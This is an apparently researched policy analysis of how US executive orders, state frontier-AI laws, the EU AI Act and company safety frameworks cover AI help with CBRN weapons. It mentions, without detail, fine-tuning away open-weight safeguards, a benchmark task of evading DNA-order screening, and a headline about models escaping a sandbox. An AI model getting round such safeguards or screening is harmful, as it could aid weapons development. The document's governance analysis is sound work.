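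The order also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI models' outputs pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats. This mattered because the department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and private evaluators cannot lawfully test a model against classified weapons designs without the government's help.

The most practical part of section 4.4 dealt with DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and a person who has the genetic code of a dangerous virus still needs someone to make the physical DNA. Providers can screen orders by checking each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and verifying who the customer is. The order required the White House science office to write a framework for this screening. Agencies that fund life sciences then had to require the researchers they fund to buy only from providers that follow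 the framework. Homeland Security had to stress-test the screening and report on it every year.

Screening catches some of what a rule on AI models would miss, because it works regardless of which model, if any, gave the advice. But the order applied only to researchers with federal funding, so a private buyer could have gone to a provider that did not screen.

The science office issued its framework in 2024, and it remained in place after Trump revoked the order. In May 2025 he told the office to revise or replace the framework.

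### The 2026 order on early access

Trump issued his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

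The order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Agencies could still look for weapons risks once they had access to a model, but the order does not direct them to.

According to Defense One (2026), an earlier draft would have asked for 90 days of access, and companies complained of overregulation. The same article describes the final order as forbidding agencies to impose licensing, which slightly overstates the clause. It only prevents agencies from treating this section of the order as authority for compulsory licences, so Congress could still create them.

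An official announced in August that the voluntary framework was ready. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework may contain weapons tests, but the government could not use them to prove compliance to other states while it kept them secret.

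The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The criteria are already too narrow for weapons assistance.

The briefing also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The federal government can therefore sometimes stop a model without a frontier AI statute. That would do little to reassure other states, because a one-off intervention over hacking gives them no rule to examine. The Institute for Law & AI cites the "Fable incident", named after an Anthropic model, as evidence that the United States needs a transparent and legally sound way to handle such risks.

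### Testing by agreement

The federal government's main civilian body for testing AI is part of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since August 2024, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements cover more than hacking, and the institute and its British counterpart included biological tasks when they tested an Anthropic model in autumn 2024.

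The agreements come closer than the June 2026 order to what a weapons-assistance ban would need, because government scientists can test a model themselves. But they are voluntary contracts, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover all frontier developers or require any public account of the tests.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A state that relied on the centre's findings would want to know whether political staff could change or delay them.

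On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary arrangement with the administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that backs out would break a promise to the President and may suffer politically, but it would not commit an offence.

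### Weapons provisions in the FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican working with Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. The bill grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also have written CAISI into statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, partly because the institute wanted stronger federal powers.

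| Matter | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named in the definition of covered models | No mention | Named in the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Chosen by classified tests of hacking ability | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers' duties | Report plans, security and test results | None | Framework, audits, transparency and incident reports |
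| Power to stop a model | None | None | Temporary emergency orders |
| Who can end it | The President | The President | Congress |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of more than 50 victims. But it replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. This wording is closer to uplift because it compares the model's help with what people can already get.

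The new wording could also weaken the law over time. If a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that explains how to make a toxin, anyone can download it, and an American developer might argue that its own model's help is publicly available too. A separate exclusion, for public information, counts only sources other than foundation models. The bill does not settle whether the same limit applies to assistance, though a court might apply it.

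Developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would have to undergo annual audits and publish frameworks that meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. No US state official has set such requirements. A violation could cost $1 million a day. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.

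Safeguards would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the safeguards would be good enough. The weapons treaties do not allow this trade-off. A chemical company may not sell nerve agent to a terrorist, however useful its other products are, and a ban on any meaningful help with weapons would also forbid this model.

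The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. The bill has no separate threshold for biological models.

California requires developers to report theft of model weights or loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The bill would require them to report these incidents within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. A model's help with weapons would still be reportable only once a catastrophic risk had caused harm, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

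The bill's emergency power comes closest to a ban. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. If tests showed that novices could learn from a model how to make a nerve agent, the government could order it offline. But a developer would not break any rule merely by releasing the model before the government acted. The bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI.

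Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give the government broader power. It would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block models it judged unsafe. Cruz has said the talks concern biological or nuclear threats (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should test the models. Senator Maria Cantwell has a separate framework, which *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) reviews for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

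### How long an implementing law must last

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months before a president revoked it with one signature. A country that implemented a weapons-assistance ban by executive order could lose its reporting rules in a single day, whereas withdrawing from a treaty like the biological or chemical weapons convention takes about three months.

A final Commerce rule would have lasted somewhat longer, because an agency usually has to propose the repeal of a regulation, take comments and give legally defensible reasons, which takes months. But the rule would have relied on information-gathering powers in the Defense Production Act that were due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed them. Before accepting a national measure as proof, another state should check both the measure and the expiry date of the law behind it.

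Statutes are harder to remove than executive orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is still in force after several changes of party in the White House. Legislatures can still change statutes quickly, as New York did when it replaced its release ban within three months. But they have to vote in public before a statutory duty disappears, which gives other governments some warning.

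There is still a fair argument for starting with an order, which could cover the period before a statute passed if a ban took effect quickly. Biden's order gave Commerce 90 days to begin collecting reports, whereas Congress took eighteen months after ratification to implement the chemical weapons treaty, and the FRONTIER Act is still in committee. Other states could reasonably accept an order for a year or two, provided the government had a bill before the legislature and a fixed date for replacing the order.

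The United States had no replacement ready when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. California's SB 53 took effect 346 days later, and in the meantime no frontier AI law in the country required developers to report how their models could help someone build a weapon.

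## Which kinds of weapons assistance do these laws miss?

None of the frontier AI laws prohibits a developer from running a model that helps someone build a weapon. The table below shows what they require instead by applying them all to the same seven invented cases. It assumes that all three state laws are fully in force, including the duties that start in 2027 and 2028. Unless otherwise stated, the developer has more than $500 million in revenue, used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, sells it in Europe and has signed the EU Code. Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, but the table treats it as if it were, under its interim rules.

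| Case | California | New York and Illinois | EU Act and Code | Order 14110 (revoked, treated as in force) | Has anyone broken these laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help, and police arrest the user before any harm | No report | No report | No fixed deadline; developer revises its Model Report if the case undermines it | No incident report | Only if the developer broke its own framework or, in the EU, neglected the risk |
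| A chemical attack aided by a model kills 30 people | Report in 15 days, but only if the dead and seriously injured exceed 50 or damage exceeds $1 billion | Same test, 72 hours | Report in 10 days | No incident report | Not through the attack alone; a missing report could be a breach |
| A developer trains a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations | No duty | No duty | No duty as a general-purpose model | Report plans, security and tests, if the model is broad and large enough | No |
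| A developer trains a general model with 3 × 10^25 operations | No duty for this model | No duty for this model | Notify the Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce risks; Model Report by release | No report | Only if the developer neglects its EU duties |
| A stranger removes an open-weight model's safeguards | Developer reports only if an unauthorised change leads to injury | Same test, 72 hours | Developer must plan for this before release; stranger has no duty | Developer reports on tests and weights; stranger has no duty | Only if the developer's safeguards were inadequate under EU law |
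| A government laboratory uses a model for weapons work | Lawful federal work does not count as a risk | Same; in New York a public body cannot be a developer | Usually outside the Act | Only companies report on models | Probably not, though the state may have broken a weapons treaty |
| A model assembles public facts into a usable whole | Developer assesses the risk under its framework | Same | Developer tests the model against its CBRN tiers | Developer reports its biological red-teaming | Not through the answer alone |

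The last column leaves out ordinary criminal law. The users in the first two cases have committed serious crimes, and a developer that knowingly helped them would have too.

### Help that harms nobody, or too few people

If police search a flat and find a half-finished chemical weapon and months of conversations with a chatbot, the chatbot's developer owes no report to California, New York or Illinois, because the user has not hurt anyone. Yet the developer may know better than anyone how far the user got and whether other users have asked the same questions. It would break state law only if it had broken its own framework, for example by switching off a filter it had promised to run, or if it had misled the public about the risk.

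The arrest counts as a near miss under the EU Code. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to review police reports, news and social media for signs of incidents, so the developer should learn of the arrest even if the police never contact it. If the developer has to revise its Model Report as a result, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. It may also have to reassess its whole Framework. These commitments don't bind a developer that hasn't signed the Code, and the Act's own reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which involve actual harm.

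The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) did not require incident reports, but it did require information "on an ongoing basis". A company that ran new weapons tests in response to the arrest would therefore have had to report the results, though under the interim rules only if the tests concerned biological rather than chemical weapons.

If the user succeeds and kills 30 people, the state laws require the developer to report only if the attack also seriously injures at least 21 others, bringing the total to 51, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices after the attack does not count towards the $1 billion.

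A developer that did not report an attack with 50 casualties would have a good defence, because the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk refers to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The laws could be read more widely, since they require developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and an attack that killed only 30 people might qualify if it could have killed hundreds. California's courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally.

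The threshold is oddly lenient compared with the rules on stolen models. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights if one person is hurt as a result, but may not have to report that a paying customer used the same model to kill 30 people. The second case is worse, and it is the kind a weapons-assistance ban is mainly about.

The EU Code has no such minimum, so one death is enough to start the 10-day deadline. The developer must also send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports would give the Commission much of what it needs to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, though the attack itself does not prove that the developer broke the Act. New York's law is less useful to anyone trying to establish fault. Victims cannot sue under it, and the New York State Senate text preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was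 responsible.

### Specialised biology models

Evo 2, an existing biology model that analyses and generates DNA sequences, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9 × 10^12, or about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a fiftieth of the threshold in the state laws.

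The state laws might not cover such a model even if its training run were larger. They apply only to foundation models, which are trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on DNA could fall outside that definition at any size. Its developer has no duty to test it for weapons risk and may publish the weights immediately.

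California's legislators knew about part of this gap. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes a finding that foundation models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The finding does not mention specialised models.

The EU reaches the same result with a different test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines list a model of weather patterns or physical systems as an example outside the rules, even though it took 10^24 operations to train, the same amount of computation as the invented biology model.

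The argument that a DNA model generates text would probably fail, even though a DNA sequence is a string of letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that could both discuss biology and write DNA sequences would be harder to classify.

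Order 14110 is the only one of these measures with a threshold that the biology model would pass, and it would do so by a factor of ten. A model like Evo 2 also has the tens of billions of parameters that the order's definition required. Its developer could still have argued that the model was too specialised for that definition, or that a university or non-profit institute was not one of the "companies" that had to report.

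### How dangerous the biological tools are

Chan and colleagues report that researchers have identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and that almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The researchers then examined 57 of the most advanced tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 23% of these (about 13 tools) had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group (8 tools) were fully open source. The study found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers did not seem to be more careful with the dangerous ones. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%, or about 11 tools.

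Researchers used two of these tools, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses proved viable in the laboratory. This is well short of designing a weapon. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests, and a dangerous pathogen would need many other traits, such as the ability to spread between people. Specialised tools are also of little use to people who cannot do the laboratory work, so the gap in the laws matters much more for trained groups than for novices.

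General models may narrow this gap by taking over some of the specialised work. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which Claude autonomously designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, and laboratory experiments confirmed that the proteins worked. The EU Code requires signatories to consider software that people may reasonably be expected to connect to a model, so they should assess what their chatbots can do with a DNA design tool. Under the state laws, a chatbot that chose the tool, ran it and interpreted the results would probably have contributed materially to any harm. But if a trained biologist uses the tool directly, no general model is involved and none of these duties applies.

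### A general model between the two thresholds

A general model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is above the EU threshold and below the American one. In Europe, its developer should estimate the compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25. If it has signed the Code, it must approve its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The developer could release the model in California, New York and Illinois without assessing its weapons risk.

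This is true even of a company that is already a large frontier developer because of another model. Its framework must cover only its frontier models, and California's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk from those models. California encourages companies to report critical safety incidents with smaller foundation models but does not require it.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers more models than its assessment duties do, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore warn the Attorney General that one of the company's smaller models was a serious danger, even though the company had no duty to assess it.

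The developer could also lose its exemption by training the model further. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) toward the model's training total, so another 8 × 10^25 operations would bring this model to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

The EU duties may not last for a given model, because its developer can ask the Commission to drop the classification by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, this standard will rise as models improve, and the Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25. A model at 3 × 10^25 might therefore leave the category because other models had improved, even though it could still help with weapons as much as before. The developer could not get the classification dropped by promising good safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards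 as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The duties continue while the Commission considers the request.

The threshold may also change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would align Europe with the American states, but it would also leave a model at 3 × 10^25 with no automatic weapons-related duties in any of these jurisdictions.

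### Does training compute still track biological ability?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now. Large general models tend to contain more information about every subject, including biology, so a compute threshold covers many of the models that would be most useful to a novice.

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of ability as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in the first year would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in the second and 1.1 × 10^25 in the third. A threshold of 10^26 would cover the first model but miss an equally capable one trained a year later, when more companies could afford to train it.

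Some evidence suggests that smaller models can do useful biological work. ABC-Bench tests whether AI agents can design DNA fragments, get past the checks on DNA orders and write instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent tested beat the median human expert, according to Chan and colleagues. In three laboratory trials, a robot correctly assembled DNA using instructions from o4-mini-high, a version of a model OpenAI sold as a smaller, cheaper alternative. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so the result does not prove that a model below the thresholds can write such instructions.

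Training compute also doesn't measure what people add to a model after training. An agent with access to databases, design software and laboratory equipment can do more than the model alone, and may give help that the model would refuse to give by itself. The Code lists access to tools as a source of risk, but only for models already in the EU's systemic risk category.

Training compute is therefore still a reasonable first filter for general models, provided the threshold falls as training becomes more efficient. It is a poor filter for specialised biological tools, because a tool that predicts the structure of harmless proteins might take as much compute to train as one that could help make a virus more dangerous.

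### Open-weight models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor or block them. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from open-weight models and obtain hazardous information about pandemic agents. Chan and colleagues conclude that monitoring, screening and withdrawal of access can't be enforced after the weights are released.

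Other protections are only partly effective. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later retrained it on data from 110 such viruses, which restored a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A newer technique alters a model's weights to make retraining less effective, but attackers who understood the technique recovered some of the lost abilities.

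None of the laws bans the open release of a model. Under the American state laws, a developer who releases a model openly has the same duties as for a closed one. Someone else who then removes the safeguards has no duties, because they would become a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 operations, and removing safeguards takes far fewer. For example, retraining a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^12 × 10^7, or 6 × 10^19, operations, which is less than a millionth of the threshold.

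EU rules also don't cover the stranger. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than 500,000 times what the stranger used. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives a lower threshold for models with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 operations, but the stranger used far less than that too. The Commission set the threshold high so that ordinary businesses could adapt models without taking on a developer's duties.

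The original developer has much stronger duties in Europe. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. The Code also requires safeguards to suit how a developer releases its model, so a developer can't justify releasing the weights by relying on filters that users can easily remove. It would have to show that the model was acceptably safe without those filters, or keep the weights private.

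The Code's security chapter does not require signatories to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense, because guarding a weaker model achieves little once a better one is public. But it also makes the first open release of a dangerous model especially important, since one company's decision to publish can lower the security that the Code requires of others.

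In the American states, the original developer of a frontier model may have a lighter reporting duty if its licence is more permissive. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. If the licence forbids users to remove safeguards, modifying the weights to remove them is arguably unauthorised, so a single injury could trigger a report. But the developer may not have to report until more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured if the licence allows any modification.

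Order 14110 covered the original model, whatever safeguards it came with, but a private person who removed those safeguards on rented hardware would not have had to report anything to the government. The duty to report on models applied to "companies", while the duty to report large computing clusters applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations".

### Government laboratories

The weapons treaties mainly bind countries, whereas the frontier AI laws were written for companies. If a federal laboratory in the United States uses a commercial model to help design a nuclear warhead, the work is lawful, and the three state laws exclude it from the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion should not cover a federal programme to make biological weapons, because that would be unlawful. But a state official would struggle to discover such a programme, let alone prove that it existed.

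SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A weapons laboratory could buy access to a model on condition that the developer kept every related risk assessment secret. The developer could then argue that it need not send California a summary of those assessments. Under an international ban, this exception would let a government exempt a company from part of the implementing law by signing a contract with it.

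New York's law applies only to developers that are "persons", which the New York State Senate text limits to individuals, companies and other non-governmental groups. A public laboratory that trained its own frontier model would therefore have no duties under the law. It is less clear whether the law would cover the main American nuclear weapons laboratories, because private contractors run them for the government. A contractor might count as a person even if the government paid for the model and owned the building.

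None of the state laws excludes the lawful activity of foreign governments. If a developer could foresee that a foreign military laboratory would use its model to make a nerve agent, it would have to treat this like any other weapons risk. But the developer would not have to tell the state about the laboratory until the weapon hurt people.

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a public research institute that offered a general-purpose model to outside users would have the same duties as a company. The Act applies mainly to models placed on the market (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026), though *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that it may also cover models they keep in-house. It is much less likely to cover a secret weapons laboratory.

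Order 14110 put one limit on the government's own work by telling the Energy Department to build its tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for outside inspectors at chemical plants, but the order did not provide for any to check that the department complied.

### Public facts in a new arrangement

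Suppose a user asks a model for help with a weapon. The model picks out the reliable sources from dozens of scientific papers, patents and old reports, and combines them into one clear plan. Every fact in the plan was already public, but nobody had put them together before.

A developer could argue that the state laws' exclusion for public information applies because each fact in the plan has a public source. The Attorney General could answer that no source contains the whole plan. The Attorney General's argument is stronger, because the exclusion refers to "a source" and to the form of the information, and the model changed that form. The California committee's contrast between a search engine and a model that synthesises information also supports it.

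If that reading is right, a large developer can't leave the risk out of its assessments just because all the information involved was public, though the answer itself still doesn't break any state law.

The exclusion could also grow over time. If the user posts the plan on a website, it becomes accessible from a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote it. Other developers could then treat the same answer as public information and leave it out of their assessments, although posting the plan would have made it more dangerous.

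Neither the EU Code nor Order 14110 has a similar exclusion. A signatory to the Code must search the web and review the literature as part of its risk analysis, so it has to know what is already public, but the availability of the facts affects only how much help the model adds. The order's definition depended on whether the model substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts, which a good synthesis of public facts could do.

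Researchers have disputed how much such a synthesis helps. In an early test by OpenAI with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. More recent results depend on the kind of task. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, novices with access to models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing the tasks, though they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

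These studies suggest that models now add a good deal to planning and analysis but less to work with physical materials. An exclusion for public information is now harder to defend than it was when models did little more than a search engine, especially if developers apply it to each fact separately.

### Why the gaps fall where they do

Most duties in these laws depend on the size of the model, the size of the harm or the developer's revenue, whereas a weapons-assistance ban would depend on whether a model gave someone meaningful help with a weapon. If two models gave the same dangerous answer to the same person, but one took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and the other 1.1 × 10^26, only the second model's developer would have duties under the state laws.

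The revenue threshold can exclude well-funded companies because it counts the previous year's revenue, not money from investors. A start-up that has raised $10 billion and sold $100 million in services is not a large frontier developer, so the state laws do not require it to write a framework or assess weapons risk, however capable its model is. A company that gives its model away may also have too little revenue to meet the threshold.

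There are still good reasons to use thresholds. A company can find out in advance whether it has passed 10^26 operations or $500 million, but it can't predict what every user will do. A duty based only on assistance could also burden every university and hobbyist that has a chemistry model. Assistance would be especially hard to define for biological tools. Chan and colleagues point out that DNA and protein models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so the same output might help a vaccine maker or an attacker.

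California's Department of Technology will give its first advice on the thresholds by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it and whether developers can apply it before training. Its advice must also reflect the scientific literature, so it could recommend a lower compute threshold if smaller general models became dangerous. But it has no instruction to review the foundation model definition, which excludes specialised biology models.

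Thresholds work best when the most widely used models also carry most of the risk. If most people use a few large chatbots, a law that covers those chatbots covers most conversations. But someone who wants to make a weapon has good reason to choose a small specialised tool or an open-weight model without safeguards. The models outside these laws may therefore account for a very small share of AI use but a much larger share of attempts to misuse it.

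## What have developers tested and disclosed under these laws?

Developers have publicly documented weapons tests of models above the thresholds, mostly in system cards, which the leading companies were publishing before any law required them. In Europe, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The European Commission reports that its AI Office has since received information from these developers and discussed improving their practices with them, but those exchanges are private. California's duties began in January 2026. The duties in New York and Illinois start later, so there is no record under those laws yet.

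A company's legally enforceable safety framework may be separate from its best-known safety policy. Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. It tests its models under both. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California would struggle to fine the company for breaking its framework, though Anthropic might still have misled the public.

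It can also be unclear which products need a report. SB 53 requires one for each new or substantially modified frontier model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. If a "Pro" version is the same model with more computing time for each answer, it may not need its own report, even though the extra time can bring out abilities the ordinary version doesn't show.

### Where the companies draw the line

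Each large developer decides for itself when a model's help with weapons becomes dangerous. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical.

| Company and version | What counts as dangerous | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon. CB-2: the ability to replace the rare experts needed for a new one | At CB-1, public release with biological safeguards |
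| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Critical: help for an expert in creating a highly dangerous new one, or doing the whole job without people | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Extra help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Release only after a review finds the safeguards good enough |
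| Meta, February 2025 | High: significant help towards a chemical or biological attack. Critical: a model that uniquely makes one possible | At High, no release until the risk falls. At Critical, development stops |
| xAI, August 2025 | A model that answers at least 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons | The model does not meet the company's standard for release |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar enough that a model crossing one would probably cross the other. Both concern a person with little training and an existing weapon. Their upper thresholds differ more, because a model could complete a known procedure without human help, which OpenAI counts as Critical, and still be unable to replace an expert in designing something new.

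OpenAI and Meta also use different baselines. OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't become more lenient as other chatbots improve. Meta's top threshold applies to a model that *uniquely* enables an attack. If a rival had already released an equally helpful model, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique, even though each new model gives an attacker another possible source of help.

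xAI's threshold measures how a model behaves rather than what it can do. If people made 1,000 restricted requests, the model could answer 49 of them and still pass. A very capable model that usually refuses would do better on this test than a weak one that answers everything, although the weak model's answers might be useless.

Suppose a model without filters raises novices' success at making a known toxin from 10% to 25%, and its filters block 98% of requests for such help. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably classify the model as dangerous and release it with the filters. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would have withheld the model until it judged that the filters had reduced the risk enough. The model would pass xAI's test outright because it answers only 2% of these requests. Each company could honestly report that it had followed its framework.

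Developers pay much less attention to nuclear and radiological weapons than to chemical and biological ones. Google DeepMind's threshold covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Anthropic's compliance framework also addresses all four, but the weapons thresholds in its voluntary policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical risks but treats nuclear and radiological risks as subjects for further research. Meta's 2025 framework leaves nuclear and radiological risks out. The companies that signed the EU Code's safety chapter must have measurable tiers for CBRN risks, so their private European documents may fill some of these gaps.

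### What crossing a threshold means in practice

A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold without proof that it has. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", but it applied the safeguards for its High capability level anyway. Anthropic also says it turned on stronger CBRN protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution. This caution is sensible, but it makes the label hard to use as evidence, because "High" can mean that a model gives dangerous help or only that the developer couldn't rule it out.

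The lower threshold also no longer distinguishes frontier models from one another. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk. Once every new model crosses that threshold, the useful information is how well the model's safeguards work and how close it is to the next threshold.

When models have crossed the lower threshold, companies have added safeguards and still released them. These releases would comply with a weapons-assistance ban that covered only the help users can actually get. If the ban covered what a model can do without its safeguards, several models now on sale would probably violate it. The red line that scientists drafted in Beijing in 2024 could be read either way.

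KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly assessment of nine companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 allows developers to make such changes if they publish them.

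In August 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, which crossed a critical threshold in its framework. It therefore paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. No comparable pause over weapons is publicly known.

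### Anthropic's evidence on Claude

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. A report on the model must therefore cover two products that may answer the same question very differently.

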